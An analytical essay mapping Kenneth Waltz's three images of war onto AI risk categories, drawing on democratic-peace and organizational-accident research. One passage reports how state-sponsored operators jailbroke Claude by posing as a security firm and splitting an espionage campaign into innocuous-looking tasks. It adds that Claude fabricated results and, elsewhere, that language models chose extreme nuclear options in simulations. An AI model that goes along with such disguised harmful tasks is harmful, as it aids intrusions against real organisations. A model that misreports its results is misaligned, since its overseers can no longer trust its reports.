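# Waltz's Three Images of the Causes of War and Their Counterparts in AI Risk

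## Waltz's three images of war and the three kinds of AI risk

In *Man, the State and War* (1959), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations of war into three "images", by whether they place the main cause in human beings, in the internal make-up of states, or in the absence of any authority above states. The book has since been a standard text in international relations, the academic study of how states deal with one another. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also use three categories: misuse, accidents and, since 2019, structural risk. The two schemes are similar enough to be worth comparing, though hardly anyone seems to have done so in print.

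### How the book came about

Waltz (1924–2013) devised his scheme while studying for an examination. In the spring of 1951, as a graduate student at Columbia University, he learned that his examiner in international relations was ill and that the replacement, William T. R. Fox, expected candidates to know the whole field. Waltz recalls in a 2001 preface that he and his wife gathered every book they could find on power in international politics. The reading puzzled him because authors who seemed to be writing about the same thing reached contradictory conclusions. In the university library, he jotted down three "levels of analysis" at which the authors were working, and he could then make sense of the literature.

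The army then recalled him. In Korea he received a letter from Columbia saying that the tenured members of the department did not understand his proposal but would let him pursue it. He finished the dissertation in the spring of 1954 under the title "Man, the State, and the State System in Theories of the Causes of War". The book was published five years later.

Waltz built *Man, the State, and War* around one question, "Where are the major causes of war to be found?" He looked for answers in political philosophy, from Augustine and Machiavelli to Kant and above all Rousseau, and then among behavioral scientists, liberals and socialists closer to his own time. He went so far back because anyone who proposes a way to reduce war assumes something about what causes it, and if the assumption is wrong, the proposal will probably fail.

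### The three images

An image, in Waltz's usage, is a view of world politics that places the main causes of war in one particular location.

In the first image, war comes from human nature or from the conduct of particular people. Waltz includes Augustine and Spinoza, who traced war to passion and human failing, as well as reformers who think that people can change and that wars can therefore end. The two groups disagree about nearly everything that matters for policy, but both look for the cause of war in people.

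On the second image, war comes from the internal make-up of states, such as their form of government or their economy. Woodrow Wilson, the American president during the First World War, thought democracies were peaceful and authoritarian states aggressive. Many socialists blamed capitalism instead. Here too, people who agreed about the cause disagreed about what to do. Wilson thought it was a duty to help other nations reform themselves politically, while the English liberal Richard Cobden thought such interference was unjustifiable.

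According to the third image, war recurs because states live under anarchy, which here means that no authority above them can make and enforce rules. Even a state that wants peace may therefore have to consider attacking first, because a rival may otherwise attack later, once it has gained the advantage. Waltz calls anarchy a permissive cause of war, a condition under which nothing prevents other causes from taking effect. He distinguishes it from efficient causes, the immediate reasons particular wars happen, such as a ruler's ambition.

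The debate over who caused the war of 1914 shows how people with the same facts can disagree sharply because they hold different images. Waltz reports that most English liberals of the time thought Germany had sought the war because the German state was militarist and authoritarian. G. Lowes Dickinson, also a liberal, argued that no single state was guilty and that the international system had often forced leaders to act with little regard for ordinary morality. Both liberals and socialists attacked him for this view. Waltz doubted that examining the evidence more closely would have settled the dispute, because each side selected and interpreted the evidence according to the theory it already held.

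### Why "image" and not "level"

That doubt explains why Waltz wrote of "levels of analysis" in the library but of "images" in the book. His wife persuaded him that "image" was the more accurate word. He says in the 2001 preface that people who think in levels easily come to think that the choice of level depends only on what seems to suit the subject matter and on their own taste. A street plan and a map of the continent are levels in this sense, because nobody has to say which of them is right.

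Nobody can see international politics directly, so anyone who wants to explain it has to form an image that leaves some things out and concentrates on the causes they consider fundamental. Holding an image therefore means making a claim that can be false. Someone who holds the second image, for example, claims that how states are organized internally matters more than the temperament of their leaders.

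Waltz allows that an accurate account of international relations may need some combination of the three images. He would answer "both" to the question of whether to study man or society, but he adds that where an explanation begins still matters. He clearly favors the third image, which he describes in the preface as the "framework of state action", the setting within which people and governments act.

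The older term, "images", is still in use, although Christopher Coker (2018) notes in *Still 'the human thing'?*, an article on technology and the future of war, that most students know "levels of analysis" better. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo mention "levels" and "images" together in *Algorithms at War*, citing Waltz's book, before choosing a military framework of tactics, operations and strategy for their study of AI and armed forces.

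### Misuse, accidents and structural risk

The AI scheme is more recent. In February 2019, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that people in the field had come to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. They proposed adding a structural perspective.

Misuse is harm that people cause by using an AI system for a harmful purpose. A fraudster who fakes a recording of someone's voice to trick a victim into revealing a password is misusing the AI system that generated it, even if the system worked perfectly.

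Zwetsloot and Dafoe define accidents as harms that arise when AI systems behave in unintended ways. Their standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. The comparison with Waltz requires a narrower category, organizational accidents, which are unintended harms that arise from how an organization builds, tests or runs a complex system. The crash is an organizational accident if, for example, the company skipped tests that would have exposed the fault.

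Structural risk comes from the incentives and situation of many actors, so changing one actor would not remove it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give an example from nuclear strategy, where deterrence depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find an enemy's missile submarines, a government that feared for its own would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it did not want war. AI would make such a war more likely even without any AI system malfunctioning or being misused.

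Later classifications keep the same broad outline but divide the risks differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, lists four kinds of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risk. In misalignment, a system acts against the intentions of its developer (the company that trains it) for reasons internal to the system. In mistakes, the system causes harm unwittingly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) again has three categories: misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which arise from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy.

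The third category is the least settled. Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) includes in it races between companies and between nations, as well as the slow erosion of trust and of people's control over their own decisions. The category resembles Waltz's third image because it includes rivalry between actors who fear one another, but harms such as the loss of trust in what people read online can arise without that rivalry.

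The three kinds of AI risk may also not be images in Waltz's sense. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, treats structure chiefly as a perspective on any risk, including risks that others would classify as misuse or accident. On that reading, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Waltz had a similar objection to "levels". In a later reply to a reader, the post's author wrote that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and that it is unclear what "mostly" means in a rule that sorts cases by what they "mostly" involve.

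Zwetsloot and Dafoe go further, saying that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if one person or company behaved differently. That is a claim about where the important causes lie, and it could be wrong, so here their scheme works like one of Waltz's images.

### The proposed matching

Each of Waltz's images appears to have a counterpart among the AI risks. The last column gives the remedy that follows most directly from each location of the cause, first for war and then for AI.

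| Image | Where the main cause lies | AI counterpart | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | Human nature, or the conduct of particular people | Misuse | War: better education, better leaders. AI: limits on access, punishment of offenders |
| Second image | The internal make-up of states | Organizational accident | War: reform of governments or economies. AI: better testing and safety practice inside developers |
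| Third image | Anarchy among states | Structural risk | War: a balance of power, or an authority above states. AI: shared rules and institutions that bind competitors |

The match between Waltz's images and the three kinds of AI risk is analytical, and the 2019 article supports it only indirectly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take their key word, "structure", from social science, where it means the environment and incentives that people face, while "agency" means what individual people do. They never name Waltz, though he probably influenced them indirectly, since both men were trained in the discipline in which his book is a classic.

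Zwetsloot and Dafoe's contrast also has two sides, while the table has three rows. They group misuse and accidents under agency because each directs attention to a single agent, a malicious user or a careless engineer, whose better behavior could have prevented the harm. Waltz's images can be grouped similarly, with people and states on one side and the system they live in on the other. This grouping fits the third row of the table but supports the second less well, because a careless engineer is a person and so belongs to the first image. Accidents belong to the second image only if the cause lies in the organization around the engineer.

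The two schemes also differ in purpose. Waltz sorts theories about one kind of event, war, by the location of its cause. Shah and colleagues sort many kinds of harm by the measures that would prevent them, and they ask above all which party, if any, has bad intent. They leave structural risks out of their plan because such risks often call for new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. Their categories thus depend from the start on who can act on a cause, a question Waltz takes up only after locating the cause.

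No author appears to have matched all three images with misuse, accidents and structural risk. Several have applied a single image to AI, most often the third. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) studies language models in simulated nuclear crises and applies Waltz's later argument that states under anarchy must rely on self-help. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 held back in games without a time limit and won none of them. Under a deadline, it turned to extreme nuclear options and won 75% of the time. The paper interprets the losses as confirmation that rivals exploit restraint when nobody enforces cooperation. This is a third-image argument, but it concerns how models behave when playing the role of states and does not classify risks.

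Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are closer to the worries behind structural risk. They argue that the hope of reaching superintelligence first could set off an intense security dilemma between the United States and China, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. They add that the race could end anarchy if the winner, or an AI system that had escaped human control, came to dominate everyone else.

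Coker comes closest to addressing all three images, and asks whether Waltz paid too little attention to technology in each. States could not govern without the means to communicate with their citizens, and a worldwide political system became possible only with the telegraph, telephone and radio. But the article focuses on the first image. Coker argues that Waltz's picture of human nature is frozen in 1959, when Waltz was writing and people still assumed that only humans could play chess or fly a plane.

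## The first image: human nature, dangerous individuals and misuse

The picture of human nature in Waltz's 1959 book comes from writers as far apart in time as Augustine, who wrote in the last decades of the western Roman Empire, and the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, Waltz's contemporary. They all trace war to selfishness, misdirected aggression or stupidity, but they disagree about whether anyone can do much about it.

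### Pessimists and optimists

Waltz calls the two camps pessimists and optimists, using both words more narrowly than usual. A pessimist believes that people have a defect that governments can restrain for a while but nobody can remove. An optimist believes that people and societies are basically sound and that their troubles are superficial. The pessimist may therefore be more hopeful than the optimist about postponing an imminent war. Some optimists think only the final cure is worth pursuing.

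Augustine attributed the defect to original sin, which had damaged both human reason and human will. He traced quarrels, robberies, murders and wars to people's love of "vain and hurtful things". Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, came to a similar view without the theology. He held that everything a person does aims at self-preservation. Perfectly rational people would see that they live better by helping one another, and would do so without a government to make them. But actual people follow their passions and come into conflict. States do the same, so each must stay on guard even against neighbors that have behaved honorably so far.

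Niebuhr blamed pride. He thought people know they are limited and cannot bear it, so they seek absolute security and mistake their own partial views for universal truths. Hans Morgenthau, the leading postwar "realist" scholar of international relations, blamed a desire for power that he thought had not changed since the time of the ancient Chinese, Indian and Greek philosophers. Both men concluded that, with world government out of reach, states had to rely on a balance of power, in which they match one another's strength to keep each other in check.

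The optimists accept most of this diagnosis but expect people to improve. Jonathan Dymond, an early nineteenth-century pacifist, wrote that anything said for the balance of power "can be said only because we are wicked", and Waltz remarks that both camps would agree. Beverley Nichols, a pacifist of the 1930s, thought war would vanish in a single generation if the peace campaigner Norman Angell became educational dictator of the world. The philosopher William James doubted that anyone could suppress the urge to fight, but he thought societies could redirect it. He proposed drafting young people to mine coal, build roads and wash dishes instead of serving in the military.

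### Why a constant cannot explain a change

Waltz's main objection is that human nature may have caused the war of 1914, but in that case it also caused the peace of 1910. People look for causes to explain differences, and human nature cannot explain the difference between those years because it stayed the same while many other things changed. Replying that human nature makes people fight at some times and not at others still leaves unexplained why they fight when they do.

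He compares the explanation to that of a runner who says he lost the race because he ran too slowly. The answer is correct, but it would be more useful to ask how he trained, how well he slept and what shoes he wore, because he can change those things before the next race. By the pessimists' own account, human nature is "the least manipulable of all causes".

Waltz also thinks that no amount of evidence will settle whether people are good or bad, for the same reason that more evidence would not have settled the quarrel over who caused the war of 1914. Someone who thinks people are bad can point to murders and thefts, and someone who disagrees can point to acts of charity and self-sacrifice. One could even argue that people must be remarkably good, since they commit so little crime given the circumstances in which many of them live.

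Niebuhr's disagreement with Augustine shows how little follows from a view of human nature alone. Augustine feared anarchy enough to tolerate tyranny. Niebuhr shared his view of man but pointed out that rulers are selfish too, so somebody has to check them. Waltz says that Niebuhr gets only one maxim from his primary cause, not to expect too much, and draws all his more definite advice from causes he calls secondary.

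Morgenthau's case is a little different, because he gave two roots of conflict and leaned on the weaker one, an inborn desire for power. The other is competition for scarce goods, which leads people to struggle for power if nobody can arbitrate between them. Waltz notes that this second root doesn't require anyone to be evil. Waltz (1988) returned to the point almost thirty years later in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, arguing that states without a common authority will live in a state of war whether they all lust for power or all want only to be safe.

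The 1910 objection is a good one, but it also applies to anarchy, which was the same in 1910 and 1914. Waltz accepts this in the 1988 article, where he says that his theory explains why war recurs but not why particular wars are fought. A pessimist could say the same about human nature. To show that anarchy is the better explanation, Waltz needs a comparison in which people stay the same and political organization differs, and he offers one in his book. He writes that Frenchmen do not wage war on each other within France, while France and Germany do go to war. The example is too simple, since France has had civil wars, but it is the right kind of evidence.

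Waltz gives the pessimists some credit. They can explain why every political arrangement is imperfect, and he thinks their warning against relying too much on reason has been ignored too often.

### Plans to remake people

Waltz spends a chapter on the social scientists of the 1940s and 1950s who hoped to prevent war by applying psychology and anthropology. Some of their proposals sound absurd. The psychologist James Miller wanted to plant a thousand trained social scientists in the Soviet Union, disguised as Russians, to find out what the population was thinking. Gordon Allport, also a psychologist, suggested that delegates to the United Nations be made to walk through a nursery school playground on the way to their meetings.

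Such schemes rested on a more respectable belief, that peoples fight because they misunderstand each other. Waltz answers that the nations of western Europe had much in common culturally yet fought one another for centuries. He also tells a story about Alfred Milner, a British official newly arrived in Egypt, who hoped that international hatred would fade as nations came to know one another. His superior, Sir Evelyn Baring, replied that he feared they would hate one another more.

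The anthropologist Margaret Mead had a better argument. She pointed out that some societies have no war, so war must be an invention, like the duel, and people can replace it with a better one. Waltz found a problem with this argument in Mead's own earlier work on Samoa. Mead had found that Samoan adolescents avoided the frustrations of American ones, partly because Samoans were more open about the human body. But she warned that an American family that copied this openness would be "building upon sand", since the children would soon meet neighbors who found it ugly. Waltz suspects that states are in the same position, and that a reform that would bring peace if every state adopted it could harm the few that adopted it first.

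E. F. M. Durbin, a British writer who traced war to individual aggressiveness, recognized that changing people would take generations and that half a dozen wars might break out in the meantime. He therefore wanted to restrain aggressors by force while the education went on. Waltz approves, though he notes that the remedy has become political. He does not object to treating symptoms, much as Frank Lloyd Wright designed a hotel to withstand earthquakes he could not prevent.

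William Borberg, formerly Denmark's permanent representative at the United Nations, blamed the two world wars on mentally unfit leaders. He wanted mental health experts to keep such people out of power, a plan that did not depend on improving everyone. Waltz concedes that screening might have kept out a Hitler or a Mussolini, but he asks who would persuade every government to adopt it, and what the others should do if a new Hitler still came to power in one country. Psychologists in the 1860s might have agreed that Bismarck and Napoleon III should be removed, but Waltz thinks acting on their advice would have started more wars than it prevented.

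### Particular leaders

Augustine and Borberg both belong to the first image, but Augustine blames human nature, which is the same everywhere and at all times, while Borberg blames particular leaders, who differ from one another and change over time. The comparison of 1910 with 1914 is strong evidence against Augustine's claim but little evidence against Borberg's, because a new leader can take office between a year of peace and a year of war. Waltz argues that Borberg's screening would not work, but this leaves open whether Borberg was right about the cause. In the 1988 article, Waltz even lists "the characters" among the things that explain any given war.

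It is hard to test how much leaders matter, because they come to power in different countries and circumstances. In *Honor and War*, Dafoe and Caughey (2016) partly avoided this problem by comparing presidents of a single country. (Allan Dafoe later helped introduce the idea of structural risk from AI.) About a third of American presidents grew up in the South, where a "culture of honor" teaches men that they must answer insults and never be seen to back down. If that upbringing stays with them, Southern presidents should care more than others about a reputation for resolve, or willingness to fight.

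Dafoe's dissertation, *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (2012), details the design of an earlier version of the study. It examined 192 disputes between the United States and one other country from 1816 to 2001 in which at least one side threatened, displayed or used force. Dafoe counted eleven presidents as Southern, including Andrew Jackson, Woodrow Wilson and Lyndon Johnson, and 64 of the disputes began while they were in office. Dafoe predicted that once a dispute had begun, a Southern president would be more likely to use force, would stay in the dispute longer and would win more often. The published article used data through 2010 and included 215 two-country disputes, according to ScienceBlog's *U.S. presidents from the South more likely to use force*.

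In the published results, disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory.

With so few presidents, such a pattern could be luck. To test this, Dafoe's analysis repeatedly shuffled the labels "Southern" and "non-Southern" among the presidents at random and counted how often the shuffled labels fitted the predictions as well as the real ones. For the three predictions taken together, they did so about 3 percent of the time. The analysis also paired each Southern president with a non-Southern one who had taken office in similar conditions, judged by factors such as US power at the time and recent US wars. Across 96 variants of the test, the median figure was 6.7 percent, so at least half of them missed the customary 5 percent threshold. The result is therefore only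 suggestive.

The comparison still suits the first image well. All these presidents governed under the same constitution, and none had an authority above the United States to appeal to, so the second and third images can explain less of the difference between them. They can still explain some of it, since the country grew from a minor power into a superpower over the period. Three of the Southerners also took office only because a non-Southern president had died, which is about as close to chance as the selection of a president gets.

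The study is limited as evidence about the causes of war because Southern and non-Southern presidents entered disputes at the same rate, about 1.6 a year. Dafoe uses this to argue that Southerners did not simply enjoy fighting, since they would then have entered more disputes. But it also means that the president's character affected how disputes went and apparently not how many there were. Most of the disputes never became wars. And, as Rousseau would have argued, a sense of honor that a boy learns from the society around him is not purely a trait of the individual.

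### What an act of misuse requires

Misuse of AI seems to fit the first image because it requires someone who wants to cause harm, but intent alone is not enough. A fraudster who fakes a familiar voice to get a password also needs a tool that can imitate the voice and a victim who is fooled by it.

He has to intend the theft, and he needs access to a system that can imitate voices. The system must also add to what he could already do. It would help a gifted mimic far less than it would help someone who can barely disguise his own voice. Finally, the defenses must fail. The company that runs the system must not notice what he is doing, the victim must not think to call back, and the bank must accept the password without a second check. If any of these conditions is missing, either the theft does not happen or AI plays no part in it.

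Intent seems to be the condition that belongs to human nature, but it may explain little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one person in a million wants to carry out a certain kind of attack, and 10 million people have the means, meaning both access and the added capability. The expected number of attackers is 10. If a cheaper and more capable AI system raises the number of people with the means to 100 million, the expected number of attackers rises to 100, although nobody's nature has changed.

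| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 10 million | 100 million |
| Share with the intent | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected attackers | 10 | 100 |
| Expected successes if defenses stop 9 in 10 | 1 | 10 |

To get back to a single expected success, the defenses would have to stop 99 attackers in 100.

The calculation assumes that the 90 million newcomers are as likely to have the intent as the people who had the means before. They may be less likely to, because determined attackers may have found the means long ago. If the newcomers were only a tenth as likely to want the attack, the total would rise from 10 to 19. But if the means once required years of training, the total could exceed 100, because people who finish such training may be less inclined to mass harm than people who do not. Estimating the danger of wider access therefore requires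 evidence about how intent differs between the two groups, which general remarks about human wickedness do not provide.

Waltz's objection also applies to AI. A constant share of ill-intentioned people cannot explain why attacks increase from year to year, just as human nature cannot explain why war broke out in 1914. Misuse fits the other version of the first image, which concerns particular people. In Waltz's terms, the attacker's purpose is the efficient cause and access is a permissive cause.

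The parallel with leaders is limited, though. In the study of American presidents, different people hold the same office and its powers, whereas in the invented example the share of dangerous people stays the same as the means of doing harm spread. A developer also has to worry about far more people than the few dozen leaders Borberg had to consider. Those leaders already commanded armies, but how much damage a developer's millions of users could do, though nearly all are harmless, depends partly on what the developer gives them.

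Access to a capable system is also an unusual permissive cause because it gives the attacker something he did not have, whereas anarchy is an absence. A developer can also decide who may use its own system, though no state can end anarchy by itself. The developer has less control over access overall, because a user it turns away may find a similar system elsewhere.

### When the misuser is a state

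A person who misuses AI may be acting for a state, although the discussion so far has assumed that he acts for himself. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which attributed the operation with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases.

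The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security firm and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Claude also made things up and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

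The operation was misuse by any ordinary definition, since intent, access, added capability and failed defenses were all present. But the operators' character explains very little about why it happened, because the group could have replaced anyone who resigned out of conscience. A fuller explanation has to cover why a state spies on foreign companies and governments. It may do so because of how it is governed, which is a second-image explanation. It may also do so because its rivals spy and no higher authority can make any of them stop, which is a third-image explanation.

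Cheaper AI can increase the number of private individuals able to mount an attack, but not the number of states. A large state already employs skilled hackers, and Claude mainly gave this group more labor and speed. Anthropic closed the group's accounts, which took away one tool but left its staff and purpose in place.

"Misuse" therefore covers cases with very different causes. Shah and colleagues sort by bad intent, which makes sense for a developer, whose safeguards have to work against both a lone thief and an intelligence service. In Waltz's scheme, the lone thief belongs to the first image. The intelligence service usually does not, although it can when its actions depend on who rules the state. If one president escalates a dispute that another would have let drop, a ruler's temperament may also affect how far a state goes in cyberspace.

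The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 is harder to place. The thieves took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Greed, the obvious motive for stealing money, would put the case in the first image. But United Nations sanctions monitors have linked North Korea's earlier cryptocurrency thefts to the financing of its weapons programs. If this theft had the same purpose, the government's isolation and fear of its enemies explain it better than the hackers' greed does.

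The thieves gained the use of AI in an unusual way, by hijacking a tool that Binance had installed for its own use. Binance's own investigation, which Futurism reported in November 2026, described months of preparation that included this hijacking and sham job interviews. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was the only novelty and that the other steps needed no AI. No developer had given the thieves access to the tool. They took it over from Binance, so part of the explanation must lie in how the company set up and guarded its tools.

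## The second image: the inner make-up of states and organizational accidents

How well Binance guarded its tools depended on how the company was organized. Waltz's second image also looks for the causes of war inside the state. Waltz introduces it by noting that people say a pot boils when they mean the water in it boils. The first image similarly treats states as containers for the people who really act. But a container can change what its contents do. Water that runs harmlessly from a faucet can drive an engine when it is in a boiler, and can blow the boiler apart if sealed in and overheated.

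### Liberals against despots

In one simple theory of this kind, governments with trouble at home look for an enemy abroad. Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French political thinker, recommended this as the best protection against civil war. In April 1861, Secretary of State William Seward urged Lincoln to reunite the United States through a vigorous foreign policy, possibly including war with Spain and France.

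Nineteenth-century liberals had a more developed theory, which held that the real interests of peoples do not conflict. They argued that both sides gain from trade, so a country can buy what it wants from its neighbors for less than it would cost to conquer them. They concluded that wars kept happening because rulers gained from them, using war as an excuse to raise taxes and tighten their control. John Bright, a British politician, told his constituents in 1858 that England's many wars since the revolution of 1688 might have profited the great landowning families but had done nothing for the nation.

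The remedy was to put the people in charge. Kant wanted those who would suffer most in a war to have a say in whether to fight it. Jeremy Bentham proposed an international court with no power to enforce its rulings, because he trusted public opinion to shame states into obeying. In the early 1790s, Thomas Paine predicted that monarchy would last no more than seven years in the enlightened countries of Europe.

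Liberals disagreed about how despotic states would become democratic. Cobden and Bright relied on free trade and good example. But Cobden wrote in an 1846 letter that nations had little chance of improving at home until relations between them improved. If domestic reform and peace each depend on the other, it is hard to see how either could start. Waltz adds that Britain and the United States could easily be patient because geography protected them. Giuseppe Mazzini, an Italian patriot whose country was still divided and partly under foreign rule, told the English in 1853 that their "present duty is war". Woodrow Wilson took a similar view in 1917, when he asked Congress to declare war on Germany and argued that no autocracy would honor a partnership for peace.

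Waltz thinks that crusades of this kind do more damage than wars fought for a narrow interest of state. A government that wants a province can stop once it has taken it, but a government that wants permanent peace has no obvious place to stop, and its enemy will probably claim to be fighting for justice too. He quotes Mao Zedong's call in the 1930s for a war to end all war, which could easily have come from a Western liberal.

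Even if every state did reform, Waltz doubts that peace would follow. "Bad states make war" is true if one calls every state that makes war bad, but it does not follow that good states would keep the peace. They would still have disputes. Liberals answered that states could take their disputes to court, as individuals do. Waltz replies that people accept the decisions of courts because somebody can force them to, and nobody can force a state. Each state would have to rely on the goodwill of all the others, and unless they were all good and certain to remain so, it would have to keep an army.

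### The socialists of 1914

Marx and his followers argued much as the liberals did but blamed capitalism. In their view, the owners of capital control the state, war is an outward form of class struggle, and socialism will therefore end it. Waltz points out that this leaves it unclear whether ending war requires abolishing capitalism or the division of the world into states. Marx could ignore the question because he expected both to disappear, but many later socialists expected states to survive.

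The Second International, a federation of socialist parties, passed a resolution on peace at each of its conferences before 1914. Jean Jaurès in France and Keir Hardie in Britain wanted workers to threaten a general strike against any government that went to war. Most German socialists thought capitalist states would always fight and only abolishing capitalism would end war. The resolutions included both views. Waltz compares the socialists to a couple who agree that their bedroom is an unpleasant color, though he finds it too dark and she finds it too light.

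On August 4, 1914, the German socialists, who held almost a third of the seats in parliament, voted unanimously to fund the war. Most socialists in France and Britain also backed their governments. The International had always allowed workers to fight in a defensive war, and each party now concluded that its own country was defending itself, since the French feared Germany and the Germans feared Russia. Karl Kautsky, a leading German Marxist, tried several tests of which wars workers should support, then conceded that each nation must "save its skin as best it can".

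A socialist party that kept its promise would have exposed its own country to defeat by countries whose parties did not. Jules Guesde, a French socialist, had warned a few weeks earlier that a general strike would be most effective where the workers were best organized, and that less organized neighbors would then crush that country. German socialists likewise feared that if they held back their own army, Russia would conquer Germany. Waltz saw the same risk for any state that reforms before its neighbors do.

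When Lenin heard how the German socialists had voted, he thought the capitalist press had made it up. He later decided that workers did share a single interest but needed a party with iron discipline to make them act on it. Moderate socialists such as John Hobson, the British critic of imperialism, still believed that socialist states would be peaceful, and many blamed the German party for failing in its duty. Waltz objects to redefining "socialist" whenever some socialists behave badly, because then no event could count against the theory.

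The vote of 1914 is weaker evidence than Waltz makes it seem, since socialists did not govern any of the countries at war. Relations between states that called themselves socialist are a better test. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1891 that a socialist France and a socialist Germany would have no quarrel over Alsace-Lorraine. Waltz could already cite the 1948 break between Stalin and Tito, the Yugoslav leader. After his book appeared, Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their common border in 1969, Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978, and China invaded Vietnam a few weeks later.

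### The democratic peace

The liberal version of the second image has much better evidence behind it. Democracies rarely fight one another, a pattern political scientists call the democratic peace. Skeptics have suggested that some other factor, or confounder, produces this pattern. For example, countries with a common enemy may be both more likely to be democracies and less likely to fight each other. Researchers can't completely rule out a confounder because they can't randomly assign forms of government to countries.

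Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, therefore calculated how strong an unknown confounder would have to be to explain the pattern away. In a well-known use of this kind of reasoning, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues responded in 1959 to the suggestion that some inborn trait might make people both smoke and develop lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers. Cornfield's group showed that if smoking itself were harmless, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. If 60 percent of smokers and 20 percent of nonsmokers had the trait, for example, smokers would develop lung cancer only three times as often as nonsmokers, even if nobody without the trait ever developed it.

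Imai and Lo calculate that, to explain away the democratic peace, a confounder would have to be 47 times more prevalent in pairs of democracies than in other pairs of countries. This makes the finding at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. They conclude that the confounders already proposed are far too weak. Their result doesn't show how democracy would produce peace, or whether peace also helps produce democracy. Cobden's letter suggests that it might, since countries that feel safe may find it easier to become democratic.

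Waltz gave little weight to the democratic peace. In the 2001 preface he calls it "a thesis, or a purported fact, but not a theory", and he repeats that no kind of state can count on peace under anarchy unless all states are perfect and stay that way. A correlation between pairs of states does not remove anarchy, since two democracies that have never fought still have no authority above them to prevent a war if one became a dictatorship. The data also come from a period when democracies often shared powerful undemocratic enemies, so they cannot show how democracies would treat one another without those enemies.

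But Waltz's objection to human nature, that a constant cannot explain a difference, also applies to anarchy, his own explanation of war. Pairs of democracies live under the same anarchy as all other pairs, so anarchy cannot explain why they fight so much less, but the inner make-up of states probably can. The evidence supports the second image as an explanation of who fights whom, though Waltz is still right to object to the larger claim that reforming states would make peace secure.

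### How organizations have accidents

Liberals and Marxists thought wars happened because somebody inside the state wanted them. Organizations also cause harm that nobody in them wants. In March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but their water could not get through because workers had left two valves closed after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to shut. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

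The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents like the one at Three Mile Island in *Normal Accidents* (1984). None of the failures there was remarkable by itself, but they combined to cause an accident, and Perrow traced this to two properties of the plant. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see or understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.

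Perrow classified whole industries by these two properties. A few of his examples show how they combine.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly predictable interactions | Post office | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University, research and development firm | Nuclear power plant |

Dams fail quickly, but engineers know what to watch for. Universities produce plenty of surprises, but their staff usually have time to deal with them. A nuclear plant can fail in ways its operators don't expect and leave them little time to respond. Perrow called serious accidents in such systems "normal", meaning that they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare.

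Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also doubted that any organization could meet the demands of both complexity and tight coupling, because people need freedom to investigate and improvise on the spot when a system is complex, but must follow central instructions exactly and at once when it is tightly coupled.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, disagreed with Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had far fewer accidents than one would expect from his theory. In their view, an organization can run a dangerous system very reliably if its leaders put safety first and it has backups for both equipment and people, trains constantly, lets those closest to a problem act on it, and learns from its mistakes.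 They found that carrier crews could switch between the two styles that Perrow thought incompatible, following the chain of command in routine operations and deferring to whoever knew most when things got busy.

The two theories are hard to test by counting disasters. If a dangerous system has run for decades without one, the organization running it may be excellent or may have been lucky. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan therefore looked for near misses in the American nuclear forces. These forces should have been an easy case for the Berkeley group's theory, since they had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful.

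He found many. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida because a satellite had come over the horizon while they were running a test tape that simulated an attack. The air defense command in Colorado learned that the report was false only when nothing exploded.

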